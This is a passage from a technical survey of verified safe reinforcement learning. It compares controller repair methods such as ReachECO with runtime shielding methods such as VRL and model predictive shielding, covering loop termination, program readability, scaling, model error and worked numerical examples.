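The *soundness* theorem states that any controller that ReachECO returns is safe for the number of steps ReachECO certifies, or forever if the boxes stop reaching new states. The proof requires the boxes to contain every state the real system could reach, including states between decisions. The proof therefore depends on the model, as VRL's does.

The *termination* theorem guarantees that ReachECO always stops, either with a repaired controller or with the answer "unknown". It assumes finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and a constraint solver that finds a solution whenever one exists. The guarantee holds mainly because each failure adds a requirement that the current controller violates, and there are only finitely many controllers to rule out. One of the test controllers has 40,000 cells with up to nine choices in each, so there could be more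 than $10^{38{,}000}$ candidates. Retraining a neural network lacks even this guarantee. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) shows that such a loop may never end if the specification covers an unbounded set of inputs.

The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO will find a repair if some controller with the same cells passes the verifier's approximate check from every start box and the search tries every possible action. A controller that is safe in reality but fails this check does not satisfy the first condition.

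Kresse and colleagues call the exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and their experiments use shorter lists of actions. The weaker result for these lists is that ReachECO succeeds if the list includes the actions a verifiable controller would need, so an answer of "unknown" may mean only that the list was too short.

### Repairs on three benchmarks

ReachECO produced a verified controller in all nine cases. One of the nine turned out to need no changes.

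| Task | State variables | Failures in tests before repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, five controllers | 2 | 12% to 33% of runs | 153 on average | 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking, three controllers | 4 | 0%, 0% and 24% of runs | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steering around obstacles, one controller | 4 | none in 1,000 runs | 39 | 42 s |

The car-following proofs hold for unlimited time. The average reward in that task also rose from 2,434 to 3,861, mainly because a crash carries a large penalty. In the docking task, even the 3,309 changed cells were less than 0.001% of the total.

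The obstacle controller had passed every test run, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. The cells that ReachECO then changed included some that test runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these cells correspond to rare failures or to false alarms.

A car-following experiment also compared ReachECO with retraining. When both methods were given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, ReachECO changed the controller's output in 8% of states, while a loop that retrained the same kind of controller changed it in 97%. Both ended with a proof. Without this information, ReachECO still succeeded, but none of five retraining runs with a neural network eliminated crashes in tests, and some lost much of their reward.

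However, ReachECO had another kind of help. For both car following and docking, someone already knew a sensible emergency response, and ReachECO determined where to apply it. The full car-following task required searches at least 11 steps deep. With 11 possible actions at each step, there are about 285 billion sequences of that length, so the search was infeasible. The 19-second result comes from a version that tries only full braking. For docking, the candidate actions came from a backup controller.

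### Repair compared with shielding

The methods use counterexamples in different ways, and only some of them still need a shield when the controller runs.

| Method | Counterexample | Response | Shield at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRL | A start state without a proof | Add a branch to the shield | Yes |
| Aegis | A start state from which the linear rule fails | Adjust the rule | Yes |
| Revel | An unsafe linear rule | Exclude it from the search for a shield | Yes |
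| VEL | An enclosure that breaks the specification | Adjust the program to reduce the error | No |
| Trainify | A cell in which the property fails | Split the cell and retrain | No |
| VESPA | A region that leads to a violation | Start training runs there | No |
| ReachECO | A box whose action may be unsafe | Change the action there or earlier | No |

A repaired controller avoids the runtime overhead of a shield. ReachECO's extra circuit, for example, runs in parallel with the original and adds no delay. Repair also removes the cause of the unsafe behaviour, whereas a shielded network may keep driving the system back towards unsafe states, as it did in the eight-car platoon.

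Repair requires access to the controller, which must also be a type the verifier can handle. VESPA needs a decision tree, and ReachECO needs a finite set of cells. Neither can directly repair an ordinary neural network, whereas VRL can shield one even if its weights are secret.

VRL's proof does not depend on the network, so an engineer can retrain the network and keep the same shield. A proof about a repaired controller covers only that exact controller, so any later change to the controller requires a new proof.

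Each change made during repair can cause new problems. VESPA rejects a CartPole tree with a shorter proof, but this check does not prevent the reward from falling. ReachECO leaves most cells unchanged, but even one new action can send the system into states it had never visited, so it must verify again after every repair.

Kresse and colleagues describe their repaired controller as close to a shield computed in advance, since the extra circuit overrides the original action in a fixed list of cells. It does so throughout each cell, even in states where the original action was harmless. A run-time shield can check each state separately, but this requires a model and computing time. Neither Kresse and colleagues nor König and colleagues compared repair with shielding the original controller, so their experiments do not show which approach reduces performance more.

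## When many counterexamples are needed: termination, program size and readability

VRL's counterexample loop, Algorithm 2, is sound, meaning that any program it returns is safe on the model, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not terminate. It may keep halving the radius around one start state without finding a proof, or it may find a proof every time and still never cover all the start states. For example, suppose the start states run from 0 to 1 and each new invariant covers half of what is left. After ten branches, 1/1,024 of the start set still has no proof, and the loop continues.

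Time may run out long before that. VRL keeps only the smaller radius from a failed attempt, so each new attempt needs another random search for a program, with fresh simulated runs and network queries, and then another search for a certificate. CartPole and the lane-keeping car both have four variables, but CartPole's four-branch shield took 998 seconds to build, while the car's one-branch shield took 183. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the number of branches may explain only part of the gap.

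### A start state that no controller can save

Suppose the scalar system $s' = s + 0.1(s + a)$ has a weak motor, so that $|a| \le 1$. A run may start anywhere with $|s| \le 1.2$, and a state is unsafe if $|s| \ge 2$. If $s$ is above 1, the best the controller can do is push back with full force, $a = -1$. Even then,

$$s' - 1 = 1.1\,(s - 1),$$

so the distance above 1 grows by 10% at every step. From 1.2, the system becomes unsafe after 17 steps at the latest. From 1.001, the controller can delay this until step 73 but can't prevent it.

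The largest invariant any program can have here is $|s| \le 1$. The rule $a = -s$ achieves it by holding every state where it is. This invariant covers five sixths of the start states. The loop must then pick a start state from the remaining sixth, such as 1.1, and repeatedly halve the radius of the region around it. After 20 halvings, the region is less than five millionths wide but still contains 1.1. No program is safe from 1.1, so a sound verifier will reject every program that VRL fits.

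The random search may not detect a problem. If it scores runs of 50 steps, a run that starts at 1.001 under full force ends at about 1.12, far from the unsafe region, so the search does not lower the program's score.

The 2019 pendulum came fairly close to this situation. A run could start at 20°, swinging outwards at 20° per second, and VRL's model calculates the next angle from the current velocity. After one step of 0.01 seconds, the angle is therefore 20.2°, whatever the push. The actual safety limit was 23°, but with a limit of 20.1°, no push could keep a run from that start state safe, and the loop could never end.

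When even a tiny region around a start state fails, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the network is unsafe from that state or that the sketch is too weak. If the network is unsafe from it, another controller may still be safe, and VRL may find one because its search penalizes unsafe states as well as disagreement with the network. If no controller is safe from that state, neither a better network nor a richer sketch will help, and the user has to exclude the state from the start set or change the machine. In the example, a motor that can push with a force of 1.2 would be enough.

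### Weak sketches and weak certificates

If the motor no longer has a limit and the runs start with $|s| \le 1$, the rule $a = -3s$ and the certificate $E = s^2 - 1$ prove the system safe in one attempt, provided the user's templates allow them.

Suppose the sketch is "return $\theta$", so the program can only apply a constant push. A push of −0.5 holds the state at 0.5 if it starts there. From any other start state, the distance from 0.5 grows by 10% per step until the system becomes unsafe. Each constant is therefore safe from only one start state, but every region that VRL tries has some width, so the radius shrinks forever. No finite number of branches would cover the start set.

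The certificate template can cause the same behaviour even if the program is good. If the rule is still $a = -3s$ but the certificate is restricted to degree 1, then $E(s) = c_0 + c_1s$ drops by $0.2\,c_1s$ in one step. This drop must be non-negative for both positive and negative $s$, so $c_1 = 0$ and $E$ is constant. A constant cannot be positive on the unsafe states and non-positive on even one start state. Shrinking the region therefore does not help, but raising the degree to 2 solves the problem.

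Sometimes a higher degree doesn't help either. With a disturbance of size up to 2, this program is still safe, but no polynomial of any degree meets the three conditions as Zhu and colleagues state them. The obstacle is the condition that $E$ never increases. A smaller region relaxes only the condition on start states, so the loop would again run forever.

In all of these cases, VRL halves the radius when the certificate search fails. An engineer could learn more by simulating the rejected program from the counterexample. If a run becomes unsafe, the program is at fault, and no certificate could have proved it safe from that state. If long runs all stay safe, the certificate template is more likely the problem, and the engineer can keep the program and try a template of higher degree. When the program is at fault, it is harder to tell whether any controller could have done better. For systems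 with a few variables, Hamilton–Jacobi methods can answer this by approximating the largest safe set, but Algorithm 2 includes neither this check nor the simulation.

### How many regions the loop could need

Even if every start state has a provable region around it, there may be too many regions. Suppose each proof covers only the start states in its own box, and the boxes have to be $1/2^k$ as wide as the start set in each of $n$ coordinates. Cutting every coordinate into $2^k$ intervals gives

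$$(2^k)^n = 2^{nk}$$

boxes. VRL centres its boxes on the counterexamples, so they can overlap, and it might need even more.

| State variables | Width halved once | Halved twice | Halved three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 256 | 65,536 | 16.8 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The three-branch pendulum shield took about six minutes per branch. At that rate, 64 branches would take under seven hours, which is tolerable. With 16 variables and each variable's range halved three times, the loop would take about nine million years even at one second per branch.

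None of the 2019 systems came close to these numbers. Eleven of the 15 needed one branch, including those with 16 and 18 variables, and none needed more than four. This is mainly because an invariant usually extends well beyond the box that VRL built it from, and because VRL tries the entire start set before trying smaller regions.

The number of branches seems to depend more on how tight the safety limit is than on the number of variables. The pendulum needed one branch with a limit of 90° and three with a limit of 23°, although the problem was otherwise no larger. But this is a single comparison. Zhu and colleagues do not report what happened at limits between 20° and 23°, or how often the radius had to shrink in any experiment. Their tool succeeded on every system they list, so the results do not show where it starts to fail.

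### When a synthesis loop is sure to stop

According to Jha and Seshia, the classical CEGIS loop must end if there are finitely many candidate programs and every counterexample rules out at least one, but it may run forever if there are infinitely many candidates. ReachECO's termination theorem relies on the finite case.

VRL meets neither part of the condition. Its weights are real numbers, so it has infinitely many candidates. Even if each weight is stored in 64 bits, two weights allow up to $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ combinations. More importantly, VRL's counterexamples do not rule out any programs. Even if the sketch allowed only three programs, the loop could keep fitting and rejecting them forever around a lost start state.

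The loop can be slow even when the set of candidates is finite. Suppose a program decides in which of 1,000 cells a car should brake, and the candidates are "never brake" and "brake only in cell $i$". If "never brake" is correct, each counterexample eliminates only one of the others, so the loop may need 1,000 of them. If the candidates are instead "never brake" and "brake from cell $i$ onwards", there are as many of them, but two well-chosen examples, one on each side of the threshold, are enough to identify the correct one.

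The *teaching dimension* of a set of candidate programs is the number of examples that a perfectly helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest candidate. Jha and Seshia prove that when only one candidate is correct, the loop can't be guaranteed to finish with fewer examples. They also prove that solving a synthesis problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard. Asking the verifier for the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one doesn't let the loop identify any more programs.

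The loop can also be guaranteed to terminate when the set of candidates is infinite, if it is allowed to ignore solutions that only just work. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) proves this for the related problem of finding a control Lyapunov function. Such a function $V$ is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and in every other state at least one allowed action makes it decrease. A controller that always chooses such an action brings the system to the target.

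Their template is a weighted sum of $r$ fixed functions, and the weights lie in a box from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$. Each round of the loop has three steps:

1. The learner proposes a set of weights.
2. The verifier looks for a state where the resulting $V$ fails. If there is none, the loop has succeeded.
3. A *demonstrator*, an existing controller that nobody has proved correct, supplies an action for that state. From now on, $V$ must be positive at that state and must decrease under that action.

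Both requirements are linear in the weights, so each cuts the set of remaining weights along a flat surface. The proposed weights always fall in the part the learner discards. If they lay in a corner, the learner might discard very little of the set. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan therefore propose the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. Each round then removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the set's volume.

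Volume that shrinks by a constant factor never reaches zero, so the loop also needs a rule for giving up. If it stops once the volume falls below $(2\delta)^r$ for some small $\delta$, the number of rounds is at most

$$\frac{r\,\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{-\ln(1 - 1/r)},$$

which grows roughly as $r^2$. They get a better bound by requiring a margin of robustness, which means that a solution must still fit all the demonstrations when its weights move by up to $\delta$. The loop can then stop once the largest ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius $\delta$. Each round shrinks that ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of its volume, so the bound becomes

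$$\frac{r\,\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{-\ln(8/9)},$$

which is proportional to $r$. The table gives both bounds for $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, using the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree 4.

| State variables | Coefficients $r$ | Rounds, volume limit | Rounds, robustness margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1,502 | 880 |
| 4 | 70 | about 34,000 | about 4,100 |
| 16 | 4,845 | about 162 million | about 284,000 |

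For 16 variables, 284,000 rounds is a lot, but it is far fewer than the $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ boxes in VRL's worst case. The bounds apply to the number of rounds rather than the running time, and each round includes a verification problem that may itself be hard.

If the loop stops without a solution, this proves that no function in the template fits the demonstrator with the required margin. A failed search in VRL proves less. A solution may still exist with a smaller margin, with actions different from the demonstrator's, or with a polynomial of higher degree. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan note that there is no known bound on the degree a search might need, and that raising it until something works can take a prohibitive amount of computation. The guarantee also depends on a verifier that returns a failing state whenever $V$ is wrong, which VRL's verifier does not do.

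The user could still make VRL stop by setting a smallest radius $\rho$ as a margin. If the proof fails and another halving would take the radius below $\rho$, VRL would mark the current region as unresolved and move on. Every new counterexample would then lie outside all the earlier regions, so it would differ from each earlier counterexample by more than $\rho$ in at least one coordinate. If the start set has width $L$ in each of $n$ coordinates, VRL could find at most $\lceil L/\rho \rceil^n$ counterexamples.

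For the pendulum, a width of 40 and a smallest radius of 5 give a limit of 64. The loop would return a program and a list of unresolved regions, which the engineer could investigate or exclude from the guarantee. With 16 variables and the same proportions, the limit is again $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, so the loop would be certain to end but could still run for a very long time.

### Reading the finished program

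Each counterexample adds a branch, so a loop that needs many counterexamples also produces a long program. Each action in that program is easy to read because it is a weighted sum of the state variables.

The conditions that choose between the rules are much harder to read. In the three-branch pendulum program, the actions contain six numbers and the conditions contain 39. Few people could tell by eye whether $17533\eta^4 + 13732\eta^3\omega + \dots \le 0$ holds for a pendulum at rest that leans 15° to the right. They could plot the region, since the pendulum has only two variables, but CartPole has four. Its four conditions contain up to 280 coefficients, compared with at most 20 in its actions. A pendulum program with 64 branches would have more than 800 numbers in its conditions alone.

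Some of those branches might be unnecessary. A later invariant may contain every start state that an earlier one covered, but Algorithm 2 never removes a branch. Finding the smallest set of invariants that still covers every start state is a version of the set-cover problem, which Jha and Seshia used in their NP-hardness proof. But the 2019 programs have only a handful of branches, so it would be easy to test every combination.

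Decision trees have the opposite problem. Each condition is easy to read because it compares one quantity with one number, but a tree may need many conditions. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to networks that control teams of drones on a 20-by-20 grid. In each step, a drone stays still or moves in one of four directions. *Fidelity* is the share of test states in which the tree chooses the same action as the network.

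| Maximum depth of the tree | Fidelity | Internal nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | – |
| 12 | 95.4% | – |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

Increasing the tree's depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled its size but added only 0.4 percentage points. Even the smaller tree relied on 50 features that Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' raw observations, a tree of depth 15 reached 78.2%.

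They leave the full trees for a model checker to verify. For a human auditor, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone decisions. Such a subtree is less than 1% of the full tree. It can show an auditor how the tree arrives at a risky action, but not whether the remaining 99% contains other risky actions.

### Measuring readability

A single decision is easier to follow in the drone tree, where it takes at most 15 comparisons, than in the pendulum program, where it may require evaluating three polynomials of degree 4. But the pendulum program is easier to read in full, because it contains only 45 numbers and the drone tree has 1,800 nodes.

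In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of readability without involving people. They estimated the effort of following a decision by the time a computer takes to calculate one action, and the effort of reading the whole program by its size in bytes. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every controller as plain Python code that performs one operation after another. Without this step, controllers of the same type but very different sizes received almost the same score.

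They fitted about 40,000 linear rules, trees and small neural networks to larger networks trained on standard control tasks and games. Trees were more readable than networks when judged by calculation time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by program size. No type of controller offered the best balance of readability and reward on every task. For example, a small network did best on a lunar-landing task, and a tree did best on Pong.

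Readable controllers were harder to find for systems with many variables. The number of state variables was by far the strongest predictor of how long the good controllers took to calculate an action. Some fairly readable controllers solved this version of Pong, which has 20 state variables, but no controller of any type solved Seaquest, which has 180. Among the networks, the more readable ones were also much faster to verify, so readability and provability seem to go together to some extent.

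These measures are useful only insofar as they reflect how well people understand the controllers. As evidence that they do, Kohler and colleagues note that their rankings agree with older user studies of classifiers, but they didn't test any of their own controllers on people. Neither measure depends on whether the variables mean anything to the reader, so a formula in $\eta$ and $\omega$ scores the same as it would with two unlabelled quantities.

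Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, designed a study in which 50 participants see situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and try to work out which action the tree would choose. The study measures how often they are right, how long they take and how much they trust the tree after four trials.

This tests whether people can follow the tree, not whether they understand it. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. One test in the tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A participant can answer that correctly and reach the right action without knowing what feature 13 represents or why it matters. Qian and colleagues list giving the features a meaning as future work. Also, all the participants saw the same type of model, so the study can't show whether a tree is easier to follow than a linear rule or a VRL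 program.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which builds programs for scheduling problems, limits their depth to 4 because large programs are hard for people to understand. It also proves that greater depth allows stronger policies, so the limit may reduce performance. VRL can't simply impose such a limit, because it adds branches to complete a safety proof. If it stopped after four branches, some start states might have no proof.

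### What the program explains about the network

Anyone who can follow a program knows what it will do in every state, and VRL's safety proof applies to exactly that behaviour. The program describes the network's behaviour only in states where the two output the same or nearly the same action.

A simpler policy can agree with a network in most states and still perform much worse, because performance also depends on where the two disagree and what those disagreements lead to. In one lunar-landing experiment, Qian and colleagues fitted a tree that agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward. A logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each action from weighted sums of the state variables, agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the network's reward.

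The same problem affects safety. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if a tree disagrees with the network at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the network's probability of failure over $H$ steps is at most the tree's probability plus $H\epsilon$. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound adds 4.2 to the tree's probability. They acknowledge that this makes it useless, since no probability exceeds 1. The model checker calculated a 0.3% probability of collision for the tree, and the network had collisions in 0.2% of simulated runs. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps explain why they did so little harm. But the evidence about the network comes from testing it, not from reading or verifying the tree.

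Zhu and colleagues suggest that a VRL program can help people interpret the network it came from. They do not report how often their programs agreed with the networks, and there are reasons to expect differences. The self-driving car took 3.5 times as long to settle under its program as under the shielded network. The search also penalises unsafe states, which makes the program behave less like the network, so the program is a poor guide to why the network fails.

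When the network and the program run together, the network makes nearly all the decisions. On the pendulum with the 23° limit, someone who reads the program can predict only the 65 actions it supplied when the shield overrode the network. For the other five million or so, the reader knows only that each action kept the pendulum inside the invariant.

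## When the policy or the system is complex

A larger neural policy does not make VRL's safety proof harder, because the proof involves only the fitted program and the transition system. A larger network mainly slows the search for a program, because VRL queries the network throughout the search and each query takes longer.

Shi and colleagues compared synthesis times for policies in three size groups, the largest with 7 million neurons by their count. VRL took much longer on larger policies, while Aegis took about the same time on all three groups. Shi and colleagues think the cause is probably VRL's constraint solving, but VRL's constraints do not include the network. Slower queries to the larger networks are a better explanation, unless those networks also controlled harder systems.

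Proving the network itself safe becomes much harder as it grows. Marzari and colleagues note that even checking a single decision is NP-hard. Of the 17 entries in their comparison of verification tools, 14 check only single decisions. The one entry for transformers, the networks behind language models, checks only whether small changes to the input alter the output, and Marzari and colleagues rate it as not ready for reinforcement learning. Only three entries cover many steps; two give probabilistic guarantees, and the third relies on a learned safety certificate.

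*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the growing complexity that has made household and medical robots viable also limits confidence in them. A shield avoids this problem only if someone can find a simple fallback program and prove it safe.

### A complex task with a simple fallback

A harder task can make VRL fail even if the machine and its safety limits stay the same. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) trained one network to keep a pendulum within 90° of upright and another with an extra reward for keeping the pendulum moving. They then fitted 50 linear programs to each network and tried to verify them with VRL's own tool. It verified 35 of the 50 programs for the network trained only for safety and none for the other network.

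The tool verified 35 simple, safe controllers for the pendulum. Any of these could also shield the network that keeps the pendulum moving, because the run-time guarantee does not depend on the network. The obstacle was imitation, since a program that copies constant motion is harder to prove safe than one that copies a network trained to stay upright. Xiong and Jagannathan therefore calculate their fallback rules with LQR instead of imitating the network.

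But a fallback that ignores the network may have an invariant that excludes states the network must visit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes an extreme case. If the fallback can only hold a robot at rest, and the shield never lets the robot leave the resting states, the robot stays safe but never moves, which makes the network useless.

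### Hundreds of state variables

Marzari and colleagues write that shields have so far worked mainly in small, discrete domains. VRL had already handled a system with 18 continuous variables in 2019, but its certificate template grows quickly with each added variable. When Xiong and Jagannathan ran VRL's tool on 20 linear systems, it found no verified program within an hour for 13 of them.

Their own method needs no certificate. It assumes that the dynamics are linear, that random noise has known limits and that the safe region is a box, which means a lower and an upper limit for each variable. It then works as follows:

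1. Calculate ten LQR rules, each from slightly different costs and dynamics.
2. Propose a schedule that assigns one rule to each block of 100 time steps.
3. Calculate which states the system could reach at each step under that schedule, whatever the noise does.
4. Accept the schedule if all these states are safe for the whole run of 500 or 1,000 steps. Otherwise, try another.

With ten rules and ten blocks, there are ten billion schedules. The method discards most of them without checking them fully. For example, if two schedules lead to nested sets of states at the same step, it drops the one with the larger set. It typically checks fewer than 2,000 schedules.

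The proof sometimes extends beyond the fixed number of steps. When the dynamics are fixed and a single rule controls the system throughout, the states checked so far form an inductive invariant if every state reachable at one step was already reachable at an earlier step.

At run time, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action and under the scheduled rule. It accepts the network's action if the gap between the two predictions, together with the real noise, stays within the noise bound assumed in the proof. Aegis also uses a distance threshold, but here the threshold is derived from the proof.

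The shield also accepts an action that leads back to a start state. This is safe only if the schedule then restarts, and the printed algorithm does not show a restart. For one test system, a drone in a changing wind, even a restart would not guarantee safety, because the proof covers the start states only with the wind at time zero.

The largest tests used a model of a helicopter with 28 variables, and several copies of it combined into one system.

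| Copies of the helicopter | State variables | Average time to find a verified schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 2 s |
| 8 | 224 | 70 s |
| 16 | 448 | 458 s |
| 32 | 896 | 2,963 s |
| 64 | 1,792 | over 1 hour |

These figures overstate what the method can do with a complex machine, because the copies do not interact. At about two seconds each, 32 separate proofs would take just over a minute. Xiong and Jagannathan acknowledge that they could have verified the copies individually and say they combined them to test scaling. The largest system they tested that is not a set of copies has 28 variables, more than VRL's 18 but far fewer than 896.

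Shi and colleagues write that they did not compare Aegis with this method because its shields "still occasionally let unsafe commands pass through". But in the experiments, networks trained behind a fully verified shield never broke a safety limit on any of the systems tested. Violations appeared only when Xiong and Jagannathan raised the noise beyond what they could fully verify. On the pendulum, raising it from 0.015 to 0.0175 lowered the average safety bound from 100% to 97%, and the shielded network then had 13 violations during training, compared with 1,890 without a shield. The objection is fair for this probabilistic version, but it applies at least as strongly to Aegis, which has no proof for the network and the rule together.

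### When the model is wrong

A shield can approve a dangerous action if its model is inaccurate. For example, suppose the model is $s' = s + 0.1(s + a)$, the invariant is $|s| \le 1.97$, and the unsafe region is $|s| \ge 2$. At $s = 1.9$, the network returns $a = -1.3$. The model predicts a next state of 1.96, so the shield allows the action. But if a worn motor delivers only half of that action, the system moves to 2.025, which is unsafe.

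The fallback program would have worked even with the weak motor. When the motor has half its usual effect, the rule $a = -3s$ gives $s' = 0.95s$, which still brings the state towards zero. The failure came from the shield's prediction, so a robust fallback alone is not enough.

Zhu and colleagues suggest inferring unknown dynamics from experiments before synthesis. Shi and colleagues infer a linear model and report that it tracked their simulators with an average error of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ over 5,000 steps. This is evidence that a linear model suits those simulated systems, but not that the simulators match real machines.

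A safer approach is to state what is unknown, assume the worst, and relax as measurements come in. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this with a proof that contains symbols in place of the unknown numbers. Their example is a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. When the driver commands an acceleration $u$, the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline\theta$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\bar\varphi$, full braking at a commanded rate $B$ slows the train by at least $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$. The invariant requires this guaranteed rate to be positive and the train to have room to stop:

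$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi)} \le e,$$

where $x$ is the position and $v$ the speed.

Suppose the train travels at 40 m/s and $B$ is 1 m/s². With the cautious bounds $\underline\theta = 0.8$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.2$, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.6 m/s² and the train needs 1,333 metres to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.9 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 889 metres. The shield can then let the network keep its speed for another 444 metres.

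The proof covers every value the bounds could take, so it does not have to be repeated when they change. Feng and colleagues also require that tighter bounds never shrink the invariant. Otherwise, new information could cause the shield to stop classifying the train's current state as safe.

The unknown can also be a whole function, such as the slope of the track at each position. Someone must then supply a limit on how quickly the slope's effect changes along the track. If a measurement shows that the slope adds at most 0.05 m/s² at one point, and the effect changes by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, then the effect 100 metres further on is at most 0.15 m/s². A measurement is therefore most useful near where the train made it.

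Feng and colleagues apply the framework to four case studies and show that a controller can also learn how to use its allowance for statistical error. It needs this allowance because the measurements are noisy. In the train examples, the noise is Gaussian and has no upper limit, so a bound inferred from the data has a small chance of being wrong, which makes the overall guarantee probabilistic.

The adaptive framework's greater drawback is the human work it requires. VRL fits its program and certificate automatically once the user has provided a model and templates. In the adaptive framework, an expert writes the controller, the invariant and the rules for updating the bounds, then proves them correct with the help of a theorem prover. The expert must also choose the right form for the unknown. If the train's response to a command is not linear, better estimates of $\theta$ and $\varphi$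 won't make the proof valid.

### Checking a backup plan at run time

A car constantly meets new arrangements of obstacles. To prove the car safe in advance, an engineer would have to include every obstacle's position in the state, and ten obstacles on a flat road would add 20 variables. Building a new VRL shield for each arrangement would take minutes, which is far too slow.

Bastani's model predictive shielding avoids computing an invariant for the whole state space. It checks only whether the machine could still save itself after the network's next action:

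1. Predict the state that the network's action leads to.
2. From there, simulate a backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated run reaches a state where the machine can rest safely, and stays safe on the way, apply the network's action.
4. Otherwise, apply the backup policy's action.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², and a controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The car needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 45 metres ahead and the network keeps the speed constant, the gap after one step is 43 metres, so the shield allows the action. It also allows the next one, which leaves 41 metres. A third would leave 39 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the shield brakes instead and the car stops one metre from the obstacle.

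If a new action fails the shield's check, the car can still follow the plan that passed the previous check, which leads to a safe resting state. Bastani proves that this keeps the car safe indefinitely if the dynamics are deterministic, the model is exact and the run begins in a state the backup policy can handle.

The backup policy needs no proof and can even be another neural network, because the shield simulates it from the relevant state before relying on it. The resting states do need a proof, because not every system stays at rest. A parked car does, but a pole balanced on a cart falls at the slightest push. For systems like the pole, Bastani uses an LQR rule near the upright position and proves that a small region around that position is an invariant. This proof must still be done in advance, but it covers a much smaller part of the state space than a VRL shield would need.

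In exchange, the shield has to simulate up to $N$ steps before every action. In the braking example, that is about 40 steps every tenth of a second. If the computer runs out of time, it can treat the check as failed and use the backup, which is still safe. Bastani also assumes accurate perception, so the shield must receive the correct positions of obstacles.

Random disturbances weaken the guarantee, since one simulated run no longer shows what will happen. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to handle them. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), this method uses random sampling to estimate whether the backup would succeed. Shi and colleagues raise the same objection to it as to Xiong and Jagannathan's method, and the objection is stronger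 here because the guarantee is probabilistic.

If the dynamics are unknown as well, a shield can learn them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) predicts a set of possible states for each step of the backup run and requires the run to return to a known invariant. In its cart-and-pole example, these sets have 99.99% confidence. Such confidence levels depend on statistical assumptions about the dynamics. Feng and colleagues criticize Gaussian-process methods because these assumptions are hard to check.

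A backup policy that can only stop the machine also interferes with the task. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that halts in front of an obstacle it could have gone around. They measure this interference as *recovery regret*, the average reward lost by taking the backup's action instead of the best one.

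They plan a better recovery. When the network's action fails the check, a planner searches through short sequences of actions and keeps only those that leave the backup available at every state. It then chooses the sequence with the highest expected reward, using the network's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. If the planner finds no such sequence, the original backup takes over.

On 13 tasks, this shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and the policies earned 29% more reward. Part of the gain comes from training, since the network learns from the planner's recoveries. Someone who can only query a finished network would not get that benefit.

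Planning further ahead reduces recovery regret exponentially, but it also increases computation exponentially. With five possible actions per step, there are 3,125 possible five-step plans and almost ten million ten-step plans. Banerjee and colleagues report that a short plan is usually enough in practice.

### Obstacles and rules about time

A safe region with an obstacle in the middle is not *convex*, because a straight line between two safe points can pass through the obstacle. Aegis cannot handle such regions, since it describes safety by linear inequalities that must all hold at once, and these always define a convex region. Shi and colleagues argue that VRL has the same limitation, because its certificates must describe convex regions for the solver to find them efficiently.

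But only the set of valid certificates has to be convex. The region that each certificate describes can have any shape a polynomial allows. Suppose a robot on a flat floor must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point $(0,0)$, and its program moves it directly away from that point by 10% of its distance at each step. The function

$$E(x,y) = 2 - x^2 - y^2$$

is at least 1 inside the circle, and it falls at every step because the robot's distance from the centre grows. If every run starts at a distance of at least 1.5, $E$ is a valid certificate. Its invariant is the whole floor except for a disc, which is not a convex region.

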